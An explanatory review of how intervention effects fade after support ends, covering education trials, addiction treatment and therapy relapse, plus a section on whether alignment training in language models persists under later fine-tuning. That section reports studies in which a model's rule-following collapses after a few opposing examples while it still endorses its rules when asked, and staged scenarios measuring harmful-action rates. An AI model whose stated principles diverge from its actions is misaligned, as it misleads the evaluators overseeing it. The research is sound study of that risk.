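# Fadeout of intervention effects once support is withdrawn

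## What fadeout is and how it is measured

Fadeout is the shrinking of an intervention's effect after the intervention ends. For example, a preschool mathematics course raises children's test scores, but by fourth grade the children who took it score about the same as children who did not. A clinic gives patients vouchers for drug-free urine samples, and some patients return to the drug when the vouchers stop. A course of psychotherapy ends a patient's depression, but the depression later returns. The term is most common in research on early childhood education, but the pattern is much more widespread. Developers of AI language models now encounter a version of it too, because a behaviour they train into a model may weaken when they later train the model on other things. In all these cases, the support stops but nobody tries to undo the change.

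### Two groups and two dates

Researchers measure the effect of an intervention by comparing the outcomes of people who received it with those of a comparison group, who went through the same period without it. They use the comparison group to estimate how the treated people would have fared without the intervention, which nobody can observe. Random assignment makes that estimate credible.

Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* that researchers have used the word "fadeout" in more than one way. Some reserve it for effects that have essentially vanished. Bailey and colleagues use it for any decline after treatment ends, so an effect can fade and still persist. For example, a language student may forget many of last year's words but still know more than if she had never taken the course. The wider sense is more useful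 because many effects shrink without disappearing.

Because tests come in different scales, researchers usually divide the difference between the groups by a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The result is an effect size. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, a meta-analysis of educational trials, prefer to use the comparison group's spread, because an intervention may change the spread of the group it treats:

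effect size = (mean of treated group − mean of comparison group) ÷ SD of comparison group

Suppose a programme raises mathematics scores by 0.30 standard deviations at its end and by 0.10 a year later. The persistence rate is the share of the end-of-treatment effect still present at follow-up, here 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. Fadeout is the remaining 67%. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated child is ahead of about 62% of the comparison group at the end of the programme and about 54% a year later.

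Quite different changes in scores can produce those two numbers. In the invented figures below, the test has an SD of 10 points at both dates, and the effect falls from 0.30 SD to 0.10 SD in every row.

| What happens after the programme | Treated, at end | Comparison, at end | Treated, a year later | Comparison, a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated group loses ground | 53 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
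| Comparison group gains | 53 | 50 | 53 | 52 |
| Both | 53 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Both groups improve, comparison group faster | 53 | 50 | 60 | 59 |

Early academic programmes usually follow the pattern in the bottom row. Bailey and colleagues describe a trial of Building Blocks, a preschool mathematics curriculum, with 834 students in 30 schools in Buffalo and Boston. The effect was 0.63 SD at the end of the preschool year, about 40% of that by the end of first grade, and close to nothing by fourth grade. Between preschool and the end of first grade, the treated children's scores kept rising, but the other children's rose faster.

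Programmes meant to raise IQ look more like the top row. In John Protzko's 2015 meta-analysis, treated children's IQ scores fell after the programmes ended, and the comparison children's scores did not rise. This does not necessarily mean that the treated children forgot anything. IQ tests rank a child against others of the same age, so a child's score also falls if she learns more slowly than her peers.

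Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026), in the magazine *Education Next*, disagree with educators who prefer to call the bottom row "catch-up" and regard it as good news. They argue that the comparison group shows how the treated children would have done without the programme, so once the groups are level, the treated children have only the skills they would have had anyway. That seems right as an account of the effect, but the distinction between the rows still matters, because a remedy for forgetting may do nothing about a comparison group that learns quickly. The argument fails if treated children pass their gains on to classmates in the comparison group, because the programme has then affected both groups. Protzko's comparison scores stayed flat, which is evidence against such sharing as a general explanation.

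### One outcome, followed over time

Fadeout and persistence both describe a single outcome at two dates. If a phonics course improves children's decoding of words but never improves their comprehension, that is a failure to transfer the gain to another skill, not fadeout. Failed transfer can look like fadeout when the test changes between dates. In a 2016 trial that Bailey and colleagues discuss, Clarke and colleagues found that a kindergarten programme improved performance on tests that mostly covered number sense. A year later they found no effect on a broad mathematics test, but the children may have kept all of their number sense. To avoid this confusion, Watts and colleagues base their preferred estimates on outcomes measured the same way at both dates.

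Even when researchers use the same test throughout, it can inflate the first measurement if it closely matches the lessons. In a large meta-analysis of educational programmes, Cheung and Slavin found effects roughly twice as large on tests designed by the experimenters as on independent ones. Part of the later fadeout may therefore be lost familiarity with the test, and the skill itself may never have changed.

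Measuring effects in SDs can also mislead. A gap of 3 points is 0.30 SD when the SD is 10, but only 0.20 SD if the SD later grows to 15. Children also gain more than one SD a year in kindergarten but less than a third of an SD a year in middle school, so 0.30 SD in kindergarten and 0.10 SD in middle school could represent the same number of months of learning. Measured in months, the standard example of 67% fadeout would then show no fadeout between those ages. Bailey and colleagues take the problem seriously but doubt that it explains fadeout. Effects often fall by half or more within a year, which is too fast for a change of scale to explain, and one preschool programme's effect went from positive to negative by second grade, a reversal that rescaling cannot produce.

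The reliability of a persistence rate also depends on how accurately the initial effect, its denominator, was estimated. An effect that falls from 0.04 SD to 0.02 SD has a persistence rate of 50%, but few trials are large enough to distinguish either figure from zero. If funders pay for follow-ups only where the first result was impressive, some of those first results will be overestimates due to chance, and the measured effect will shrink at follow-up even if the true effect has not changed.

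### Drug-free samples and relapses

Trials of contingency management, which gives patients vouchers or prizes for verified behaviour, measure outcomes using laboratory results. In *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction*, Ainscough, McNeill and colleagues (2017) used the percentage of samples free of the drug and the longest unbroken period of abstinence. They converted both into Cohen's d, another measure of the difference between groups in SD units. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* reports a d of 0.70 for abstinence from stimulants, which means that about 76% of the treated patients did better than the average patient in the control condition.

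These measures suit the treatment period better than the time after it. A patient who gives three samples a week can build up a twelve-week streak, but a single sample taken six months later cannot show a streak. Follow-up data are also scarce. Ten of the 22 trials that Ainscough and colleagues reviewed had a follow-up, but usable data were available for only three. Their analysis therefore covers only the treatment period and cannot be used to calculate a persistence rate.

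Where follow-up results exist, researchers often express them as odds of abstinence. If 40% of treated patients and 25% of comparison patients give a clean sample, the odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, and the odds ratio is 2. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so a fall from 2 to 1 is complete fadeout, even though 1 is half of 2. Calculating the share of the effect that persists requires taking logarithms of the odds ratios first. On that scale, half of the original effect remains when the odds ratio is about 1.41. Watts and colleagues convert odds ratios into SD units so that they can analyze yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a teenager drinks, together with test scores.

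Studies of psychotherapy usually measure fadeout by the relapse rate, the share of recovered patients who fall ill again. *Durability of treatment effects following internet‐delivered cognitive behavioural therapy* cites relapse rates of 18.5% to 46.5% for depression in the two years after cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on habits of thought and action. These rates don't show how much of the therapy's effect remains, because they have no comparison group. If 40% of treated patients relapse but 60% would have relapsed without therapy, the therapy is still working. Some trials do include a comparison group. *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention* pools such trials in patients whose depression had lifted and gives a hazard ratio of 0.50 for the first twelve months, meaning that new episodes occurred at half the rate in the CBT groups as in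 the comparison groups.

The relapse rate also depends heavily on how relapse is defined. *Metacognitive Therapy for Depression*, a three-year follow-up of one small trial, uses two definitions. Twelve of 30 patients (40%) had at least one new episode after treatment. Of the 26 patients who met the recovery criteria at the end of treatment, four (15%) no longer met them at follow-up. Five of the 13 who had not recovered by the end of treatment had done so by follow-up, so the number of recovered patients rose from 26 to 27. A relapse rate leaves out patients who recover later, so it can be substantial even when the treated group as a whole stays the same or improves.

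### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a large neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most companies disclose little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these models.

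In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar material. Midtraining continues on a smaller, more selective collection, here 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering. A further stage trains the model to handle long documents.

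The later stages, together called post-training, turn the network into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example responses to imitate. Olmo's developers then train it on pairs of better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the larger Olmo model, training through the end of the document stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The developers later continued the RL for another 21 days to make an improved version, so a model may go through a lot of other training after it picks up a behaviour in SFT.

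Alignment fine-tuning trains a model on examples of how it should conduct itself, including which rules to follow, what to refuse and what to care about. "Short" means short compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which one thousand examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used 2 to 10 million tokens to fine-tune models on a task, and 10 million tokens is about one part in 590,000 of Olmo's pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that 151 kilobytes of added information, the size of one photograph, can adapt a pretrained model to perform strongly on some tasks. They studied mathematics, translation and instruction following, so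 their result does not show how firmly a model adopts a value or a rule.

Alignment can also begin before the model sees any example conversations. In alignment midtraining, developers train the model on documents that describe the facts, rules or motives that should guide it.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) measures fadeout as the share of the gap between the original model and the aligned one that closes during later training. Suppose a model chooses a harmful action in 60% of staged scenarios before alignment training, 10% just after it, and 54% after further training on other things. Alignment training lowered the rate by 50 points and later training reversed 44 of them, so the loss is 88% and the persistence rate is 12%. The three rates are invented, but de la Fuente and Conmy did find a loss of 88% at the worst point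 for a model with alignment SFT alone. That result comes from a single training run, so its exact size deserves little weight.

The zero point of this measure is the model before alignment training. A strict comparison group would be a copy of that model given the same later training but no alignment training. This comparison matters whenever the later training would itself have changed the original model's score. Experimenters can make an exact copy of a model, which is impossible in trials with people.

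### Later training that reinforces, opposes or has no bearing on a behaviour

How much of a behaviour survives depends heavily on what the later training contains. Baines and colleagues tested this with a fictional task in which a model chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Midtraining documents had taught one model to follow a charter of rules and another to maximise profit. The later fine-tuning examples could favour the charter, favour profit, or be ambiguous, with both motives leading to the same ship. After 8,192 ambiguous examples, the charter model followed the charter in 90% of test cases where the motives led to different ships. Replacing 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit lowered the figure to 13%.

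Those 164 examples opposed the behaviour, as if a clinic had begun paying its patients to take drugs. A collapse under such opposition is not fadeout. Later training can also reinforce a behaviour, as examples that favour the charter do. This resembles a continuing voucher scheme or a booster session after therapy. Unrelated later training, such as practising mathematics or answering everyday questions, neither rewards nor penalises the behaviour. Papers often call such training benign. It is the counterpart of withdrawn support, in which the patient no longer earns vouchers and goes on with ordinary life.

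The ambiguous examples do not quite belong in the unrelated class, because the charter's choice was correct in every one of them and so was still rewarded. The label "unrelated" also needs checking, because if 164 examples can reverse a preference, a large set of ordinary questions and answers might contain enough opposing examples to affect it without anyone noticing.

The choice of outcome matters here as much as it does in schools. In conversation, the charter model with the 164 opposing examples recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one without them, so an evaluator who only asked the two models about their principles would have found no loss.

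A patient changes between the last voucher and the follow-up visit, whatever happens in those months, but a model's weights change only when somebody trains it again. De la Fuente and Conmy therefore plot the loss against the number of later training examples, whereas a follow-up of patients or pupils would count months.

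## How fast educational gains fade, and what remains in adulthood

Enough randomised trials in education now include a follow-up for researchers to estimate a typical rate of fadeout. Watts and colleagues treated fadeout as a forecasting problem. If two programmes both raise scores by 0.30 SD by the end, what else would a researcher need to know to predict which will have the larger effect a year later?

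### The trials

Watts and colleagues found 305 studies through eight earlier meta-analyses, on subjects from phonics teaching to adolescent drug use. They kept a study only if it had assigned participants at random, measured a cognitive or social-emotional outcome, and followed the same participants for at least six months after the programme ended. Social-emotional outcomes include behaviour, mood and substance use. Eighty-five studies met these criteria. Of those rejected, 109 were not randomised and 89 had no adequate follow-up.

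The main analysis excludes another 16 studies because they did not use the same measure at the end of the programme and at follow-up, leaving 69. Some tested more than one programme, so the 69 studies provide 87 comparisons between a treated group and a comparison group. These comparisons are the "87 randomized controlled trials" in the paper's abstract. The averages and rates below come from these 69 studies.

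Within each comparison, the researchers paired each outcome's effect at the end of the programme with its effect at follow-up. They could do this for 461 outcomes, 431 of which had a follow-up at 6 to 12 months. The children ranged from newborns to 14-year-olds, and the average programme lasted a little over seven months.

### From the end of a programme to the follow-up

The average effect was 0.30 SD at the end of the programme, 0.21 SD at 6 to 12 months and 0.07 SD at one to two years. After that, the averages lie between 0.08 and 0.14 SD, but they come from few studies and are very imprecise. The slight rise in the later years probably reflects a change in which programmes were being measured rather than a recovery, because the trials that followed participants for longer had started with larger effects.

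To forecast the result for a single outcome, Watts and colleagues fitted a straight line through the pairs of effects, giving more weight to precise results. For the follow-up at 6 to 12 months they obtained:

follow-up effect = 0.46 × end effect + 0.06

For an end effect of 0.30 SD, the forecast is 0.138 + 0.06 = 0.198 SD, so 66% of the effect persists. For an end effect of 0.15 SD, it is 0.069 + 0.06 = 0.129 SD, or 86%. The slope, 0.46, describes only the part of the follow-up effect that rises and falls with the end effect. The researchers nonetheless call it a persistence rate and conclude that 46% of the initial impact persists and the rest fades (they write 56%, a slip for 54%). Their rule of thumb, halving the end effect, would give 0.15 SD in the first example, about a quarter less than the forecast.

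Small effects seem to last better because the equation adds the same constant, 0.06, to every forecast, whatever the size of the end effect. Most of the apparent difference in fadeout between age groups comes from the size of their end effects. Programmes for children over seven had an average effect of 0.21 SD at the end and 0.19 SD at follow-up, while programmes for younger children went from 0.42 to 0.24 SD. The equation does not include age, yet it forecasts follow-up effects of 0.16 SD for the older children and 0.25 SD for the younger ones. If programmes for older children had larger end effects, those effects would probably fade more as well.

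The constant is harder to interpret. It may reflect benefits that the first test didn't capture, as when a reading programme makes children fonder of books and their reading scores improve later. But chance can also produce a constant like this. Suppose two trials test a programme whose true effect is 0.20 SD and never fades. By luck, the measured effect at the end of the programme is 0.10 SD in one trial and 0.30 SD in the other. A year later, the best guess for both is 0.20 SD, so the small effect seems to have doubled and the large one to have shrunk by a third. A line fitted to many such trials would have a slope near zero and a large constant, even though the effect hadn't faded. In real trials the luck partly carries over, because a treated group that happened to contain abler children still contains them a year later. The slope of 0.46 is therefore good for forecasting later effects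 but an uncertain measure of how much learning lasts.

Selection of impressive early results could explain part of the drop in the average effect from 0.30 to 0.21 SD, but chance errors that raise and lower results equally could not. Consistent with such selection, less precise trials, which are mostly small, reported larger effects, and this relationship was much stronger at the end of the programmes than at follow-up. Watts and colleagues suggest that small programmes may offer more intensive support, but inflated early results would produce the same pattern. The researchers also checked for a surplus of barely significant results, which would suggest selection, and found little sign of one.

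The forecast for 6 to 12 months is fairly robust. A second statistical model, which accounts for similarities among results from the same study, gave a slope of 0.45 and a constant of 0.04. Forecasts for one to two years are much weaker. Only 90 outcomes were measured that late, and the slope in the second model fell to 0.13, with a margin of error that included zero.

### What fails to predict persistence

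Educators have many theories about which programmes should last: longer ones, earlier ones, those that involve parents, those that teach several skills at once. Watts and colleagues tested twelve such features by fitting the line separately to programmes with and without each one. The slopes for eight of the features were:

| Feature of the programme | Slope with the feature | Slope without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
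| Children aged seven or younger | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Seven months or longer | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Involved parents | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Added time to the school day or year | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Began after 2000 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Targeted both cognitive and social-emotional skills | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Selected children by ability | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Targeted language or literacy | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The slopes range from 0.15 for broad programmes to 0.56 for programmes with older children, all well below 1, the value at which a larger end effect would carry over in full. Breadth and age are the only features for which the two slopes differed by more than chance would easily explain, and neither difference remains significant after a strict correction for running twelve tests. The age difference reversed at one to two years, when effects of early programmes seemed to persist better. The researchers had not registered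 their analyses in advance and describe them as largely exploratory, so a school board would be unwise to prefer narrow programmes on this evidence.

These results are weak even though the slope varied widely between studies. Its standard deviation was 0.24, so values from about 0.2 to 0.7 would be common. Entering all the features together lowered the standard deviation only to 0.18, and adding details of how each study had measured its outcomes did not lower it further. Some features may have had too few cases to show an effect. For example, only 5% of the outcomes came from programmes that added school time. Studies also reported family background too patchily for the researchers to use it.

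In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that effects of equal initial size on the two kinds of skill had faded at about the same rate at 6 to 12 months. At one to two years, cognitive effects had lasted slightly better, if there was any difference. The 86 trials they analysed, an overlapping set, had 56,662 participants. Many researchers had expected the type of skill to matter more than the design of the programme, with test scores fading and gains in self-control or motivation lasting. They may have believed social-emotional gains were durable because these gains are smaller to begin with, and small effects lose less.

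Another theory is that early gains last longer in open-ended skills, such as vocabulary, than in skills with a ceiling, such as knowing the 26 letters of the alphabet. Every child soon learns the letters, so a head start in them should disappear within a year or two, while a head start in vocabulary might last. Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, found no evidence for this theory over 6 to 12 months. In some of their models, effects on skills with a ceiling persisted slightly better. Nine-tenths of their outcomes measured reading and language, so the result is weak evidence about mathematics.

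Fadeout is a strong tendency, but a minority of effects did last. Of 199 effects larger than 0.20 SD at the end of a programme, 37 (19%) had not shrunk a year later. Watts and colleagues read through the list of 37 and found nothing that connected them, and researchers have no way to identify such effects in advance. Chance probably put some results on the list and kept others off it, so 19% is only a rough estimate of how often an effect of this size persists in full.

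### A state programme whose effect turned negative

The result of a single trial can differ from the average over many. Tennessee's Voluntary Pre-K programme offers four-year-olds from low-income families a year of full-day schooling, with a licensed teacher and at most 20 children in a class. Seventy-nine sites had more applicants than places in 2009 and 2010. A team at Vanderbilt University put each site's applicants in random order, and staff offered places from the top of each list. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues followed 2,990 of these children through sixth grade, when they were about 12, and reported the results in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (2022).

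Lipsey, Farran and Hofer (2015), in *A Randomized Control Trial of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten Program*, tested 1,076 of the children whose parents had agreed to closer study. At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, children in the programme scored 0.32 SD higher on a combined measure of literacy, language and mathematics, with the largest gains in literacy. Their kindergarten teachers also rated them as better prepared. By the end of kindergarten, most of the effects on test scores were no longer distinguishable from zero, and in the following years nearly all the effects on the same tests were slightly negative.

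From third grade onwards, scores for the larger sample came from state tests. The table gives the estimated effect of attending the programme, with the sample weighted to resemble pre-kindergarten children across the state. A negative number means that children who attended did worse.

| Grade | Children with scores | Reading or English (SD) | Mathematics (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third | about 2,440 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
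| Fourth | about 1,590 (first year's intake only) | −0.29 | −0.37 |
| Fifth | about 1,100 (second year's intake only) | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Sixth | about 2,600 | −0.28 | −0.40 |

These figures are corrected for children whose attendance didn't match their lottery result. About 87% of the children with an offer attended, but so did 34% of those initially on the waiting list, when seats became free. The lottery therefore changed attendance by 53 percentage points. To estimate the effect of attending, the researchers multiplied the effect of the offer by about 1.9, which is 1 divided by 0.53. Without this correction or the weighting, the gaps between the two lottery groups are smaller, at −0.18 SD in sixth-grade mathematics and −0.06 SD in third-grade reading. They are in the same direction as the adjusted gaps, though the reading gap could be due to chance.

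The evidence that the harm grew over the years, as Durkin and colleagues describe, is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. Tennessee changed its state test in the middle of the period, and a breakdown in the new system destroyed a year of scores for each intake, so the fourth- and fifth-grade figures come from different children. The comparison between third and sixth grade covers both intakes but uses different tests.

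Fadeout can shrink an effect to zero, through forgetting or faster learning in the comparison group, but a negative effect means the programme did some harm or displaced something better. Of the comparison children whose care the researchers could trace, 63% had stayed at home with a parent, relative or other carer. Later schooling does not explain the gap, because the two groups went on to schools and teachers of similar quality.

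One clue is that, by the end of sixth grade, school records showed that 23.1% of the children offered pre-kindergarten had broken a school rule, against 18.5% of the others. Durkin and colleagues speculate that a teacher with 20 four-year-olds has to control their behavior, which gives the children less practice at controlling themselves, but they have not tested this directly. More of the offered children were also receiving special education in sixth grade (11.7% against 8.4%), but pre-kindergarten gave schools an extra year to identify children for it, and children tend to keep that classification. When the researchers filled in missing records with estimates, the special education difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while the test results did not change.

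Other preschool trials found that effects faded without reversing. In the national randomised study of Head Start, the federal preschool programme, gains in literacy and language had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. In Boston, children who won a preschool lottery scored no differently in third grade from those who lost, although nearly all of those who lost attended some other preschool. Tennessee's is the only randomised trial of a whole state's programme, so it deserves considerable weight as evidence about statewide programmes. Without a second such trial, nobody can tell whether the reversal is typical.

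### Adult benefits after faded scores

Several well-known studies suggest that programmes can affect adult life even when children's test scores have returned to the level of the comparison group, so the skills they teach may not be the only cause of their lasting effects. In a separate evaluation of Boston's public preschools, Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2023) found that children who won a place in a random draw went further in their education as adults than those who did not, although the two groups had similar test scores in elementary school.

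The most famous case is the Perry Preschool Project, an intensive programme for African American children from very poor families that ran in Ypsilanti, Michigan, from 1962 to 1967. Its effect on their IQ scores had fallen to about zero by third grade, yet as adults they had higher earnings, more employment and less crime than the comparison group. Researchers often cite Perry as proof that a benefit can disappear and later return.

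The details of the project weaken that reading. It was tiny, with analyses using between 60 and 120 participants. Much of its estimated return to the public depends on lower crime among the men, but when Michael Anderson reanalysed the data in 2008, he found only weak support for that effect and little sign of it in other early childhood trials. Bailey and colleagues also point out in *Education Next* that the fadeout was incomplete, since effects on school achievement tests remained noticeable throughout childhood and adolescence even though the IQ effect had gone. Averaged over all the outcomes, the effect is smaller but never fully disappears, so the dramatic disappearance and return comes from pairing the IQ scores with the crime figures.

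Project STAR is harder to dismiss because it involved thousands of pupils. This class-size experiment randomly assigned children to classrooms in their first years of school. In *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, Chetty and colleagues (2011) used the random assignment to compare children in better and worse classrooms. Better classrooms raised test scores at first. This advantage faded, but differences reappeared in adult outcomes, including earnings.

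The evidence on Head Start is less consistent. David Deming compared siblings when only one had attended, and found adult benefits after test scores had faded. Remy Pages and colleagues later followed the same families for longer and found smaller benefits. Among children who attended more recently, they found mostly negative effects. Neither study randomly assigned children to Head Start, and parents may have had reasons for sending one child and not the other.

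Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because researchers are more likely to remember surprising results than dull ones. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, therefore searched for every randomised trial in the United States that tested an educational programme before high school and measured outcomes both at the end of the programme and in adulthood. They found 29 programmes in 25 studies, including Perry and STAR. The adult outcomes, measured on average 14 years after the programme, included education, employment, crime, health and substance use.

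They averaged the results in two ways. One method counts every reported outcome separately. The other first averages each programme's outcomes at each date, so that a study with dozens of outcomes cannot dominate.

| When measured | Every outcome separately (SD) | One average per programme (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of programme | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 6 to 12 months later | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1 to 2 years later | 0.13 | 0.06 |
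| Adulthood | 0.11 | 0.04 |

In both columns, the effect shrinks after the programme and then stays at roughly the level it has reached, rather than vanishing and coming back. In *Education Next*, Bailey and colleagues summarise the adult effect as about 0.05 SD, which in these trials corresponds to an increase of about three percentage points in college enrolment. However, the two calculations give quite different estimates of the adult effect, with 0.11 SD almost three times 0.04 SD.

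Differences in statistical significance can make an effect seem to disappear and then return. Suppose a programme's effect on test scores fades from 0.20 SD to 0.02 SD, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The programme later raises college enrolment by three percentage points, a statistically significant effect equal to 0.05 SD. A trial that cannot distinguish 0.02 from zero usually cannot distinguish 0.02 from 0.05 either, so the two results may reflect the same small effect.

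For 13 of the programmes, Hart and colleagues could also follow identical outcomes in childhood, as the larger meta-analysis of fadeout did. The slope at 6 to 12 months was 0.51, close to the 0.46 that Watts and colleagues found. This is only a partial replication, because some of the studies appear in both datasets.

The 29 programmes are not a fair sample, because researchers rarely pay to trace participants for decades unless the early results were striking. The average programme may well have a smaller adult effect than the average of these 29. Two of the 29 also gave booster sessions during high school, so their support had not entirely stopped. The paper is a draft that has not been peer-reviewed, and the researchers did not preregister its analyses. Removing one study at a time generally did not change their results.

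### Where adult benefits could come from

The most popular explanation among researchers is that tests don't measure the skills that matter. On this account, a good kindergarten teacher raises both reading scores and self-discipline, and the reading gain fades while the self-discipline lasts and helps in the labour market. Chetty and his colleagues have suggested that effects on such non-cognitive skills may not fade. Some evidence supports this view, since effective teachers and some preschools improve later school attendance and reduce crime, and some social-emotional effects in Perry outlasted the effect on IQ.

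The idea that social-emotional gains explain the adult effects fails the most direct test available as a general explanation, because these gains fade about as fast as cognitive ones in the trials that measured outcomes both at the end of the programme and later. In the trials with adult follow-up, the average effect at the end of the programme was also smaller for social-emotional outcomes (0.08 SD) than for cognitive ones (0.24 SD). If half of the social-emotional effect fades within a year, 0.04 SD remains. That could produce the lower estimate of the adult effect only if all of it carried over into education, employment and health, which seems unlikely. However, the tests of fadeout covered at most two years and only the traits that researchers chose to measure.

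An intervention may also benefit people later in life without giving them a lasting advantage in any skill. A charter middle school may raise a pupil's marks just long enough to get her into a good high school, which then prepares her for college. By then, the original gain in marks could have disappeared without harming her prospects. In a 1988 review, Martin Woodhead compared such a sequence to a relay race, with one advantage passing the baton to the next. The idea fits the Boston results and the constant in the forecasting equation, which represents follow-up effects that the end effect does not account for.

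The weakness of attributing adult benefits to unmeasured pathways is that hardly any result could count against it. In Perry, the cognitive and social-emotional skills that researchers measured explain much less than the full adult benefit. Some economists call the unexplained part "social policy dark matter". Attributing that part to unmeasured pathways doesn't explain it unless someone specifies a pathway in advance and then measures it. But researchers can test the pathway in the charter-school example by checking which high schools the pupils entered.

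The benefits may shrink without disappearing. If an effect falls from 0.30 SD to 0.05 SD, most trials will report no significant difference, but children may still have a small advantage in many areas of life. Bailey, Watts, Hart and their colleagues develop this idea in what they call the Large Interconnected Network Theory. In their account, skills and surroundings influence one another, so a gain in phonics also slightly improves a child's vocabulary, enjoyment of books and relations with teachers, and each of these improves the others. The original gain fades as it spreads, but the child remains slightly better off overall.

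The averages fit this explanation better than the other two. It predicts that effects in adulthood will be about as large as the faded effects in childhood, as they were in the 29 programmes. It also predicts that the type of skill a programme teaches should matter little, which is consistent with the similar rates of fadeout for cognitive and social-emotional skills. This second match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already knew that fadeout was common across skill types when they developed the theory. Hart (2025), in *Understanding Child Skill Development by Examining Longitudinal Educational Intervention Impacts*, reports promising support for the theory, but she is one of its originators, and nobody has yet tested it on a large set of new trials.

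The theory also implies that programmes with larger and broader effects when they end should have larger effects in adulthood, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hart and colleagues found some correspondence between end-of-programme and adult effects in their 29 programmes, but not a very strong one. A 2018 review of school choice programmes by Collin Hitt and colleagues found no relationship between short-term and long-term effects.

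## Why educational gains fade

After most early academic programmes, the treated children keep learning, but more slowly than the comparison group. An explanation of fadeout therefore has to account for slower growth as well as loss. Researchers have looked for the cause in children's memory, what schools teach next, lasting differences between children, and the skills that programmes teach.

### Forgetting

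Forgetting alone can make an effect fade. In memory experiments going back to Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, people learn material they would never otherwise meet and then take the same test repeatedly. Their scores fall even though nobody else is catching up. Bailey and colleagues note that the curves from these experiments often resemble those of fading programme effects. People are also more likely to forget when they stop practising old material and take in new material, as a child does when she returns to ordinary lessons.

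Treated children's scores keep rising, but forgetting can still contribute to fadeout, as Campbell and Frey showed in 1970 with a simple model. In their model, children who know more forget more and learn less, so two groups in the same lessons converge.

Suppose a test covers 100 facts, of which treated children know 60 at the end of a programme and comparison children know 40. Over the next year, every child learns 45% of the facts she doesn't know and forgets 15% of those she does. The treated children learn 18 facts, forget 9 and end at 69. The comparison children learn 27, forget 6 and end at 61. The gap falls from 20 facts to 8. Of that 12-fact drop, 9 come from the comparison children learning more and only 3 from the treated children forgetting more.

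The rates in this example are invented, but real data show a similar split. Kang, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The Roles of Transfer of Learning and Forgetting*, studied children from the trial of Building Blocks, a preschool mathematics curriculum. They looked for test items that a child answered correctly at the end of preschool but incorrectly a year later. Treated children had more of these reversals than comparison children, and the difference accounted for about a quarter of the fadeout in that year. Most of the rest came from the comparison group catching up. The method misses items that a child forgot and then relearned, so forgetting may be more common than the estimate suggests.

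Kang and colleagues also tested for transfer, which occurs when knowing one piece of mathematics helps a child learn others. Strong transfer would help treated children stay ahead, but the estimated effect was small and not statistically significant.

*The environment in raising early intelligence* (Protzko, 2015) combined 39 trials with 7,584 children and found that treated children lost their IQ advantage without any rise in the comparison group's scores. Bailey and colleagues report that the average effect was 0.37 SD at the end of the programmes and shrank by about 0.10 SD a year. At that rate it would disappear in under four years. Among programmes that could reasonably be expected to raise IQ, the effect started at 0.52 SD but shrank by 0.13 SD a year, so it would last only a few months longer.

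Because IQ scores are relative to age, the fall could reflect slower learning rather than forgetting. In UC Santa Barbara's *The Fadeout Effect*, Protzko explains the fall by saying that intelligence adapts to the demands of a child's surroundings and drops back when those demands ease. Some theories of development predict instead that a child whose intelligence has risen will seek out more demanding books, friends and activities, which will keep her ahead. The falling scores are evidence against those theories. They are weaker evidence for Protzko's explanation, because anything else that slowed the treated children's intellectual growth would also lower their scores.

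Some gains may also fade because the programme never raised general intelligence, but in one trial a gain in general intelligence faded too. The psychologist Arthur Jensen called gains from cognitive training "hollow" because he thought training improves performance on particular tests but not the general ability behind them. Protzko tested this idea in a 2016 reanalysis of a trial with 985 children, whose programme ran from birth to age three. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence*, the programme raised the general factor underlying the tests at age three, but the effect had gone by age five.

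### Catch-up by the comparison group

Many programmes teach children things they would soon have learned at school anyway. Bailey and colleagues describe a tutoring programme that gave first graders a lot of practice in fast arithmetic. Two years after it ended, the comparison children had fully caught up on the same arithmetic test.

Economists who model how children build skills explain fadeout by the total amount of teaching children receive. Suppose treated children get three units of mathematics teaching in preschool and one in kindergarten, while comparison children get two units in each year. The treated children are ahead after preschool, but both groups have had four units by the end of kindergarten. If only the total matters, the effect disappears even though no child has forgotten anything. A skill that responds readily to a programme will usually respond to later lessons too,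 which is why Thomas and colleagues call this plasticity a "double-edged sword".

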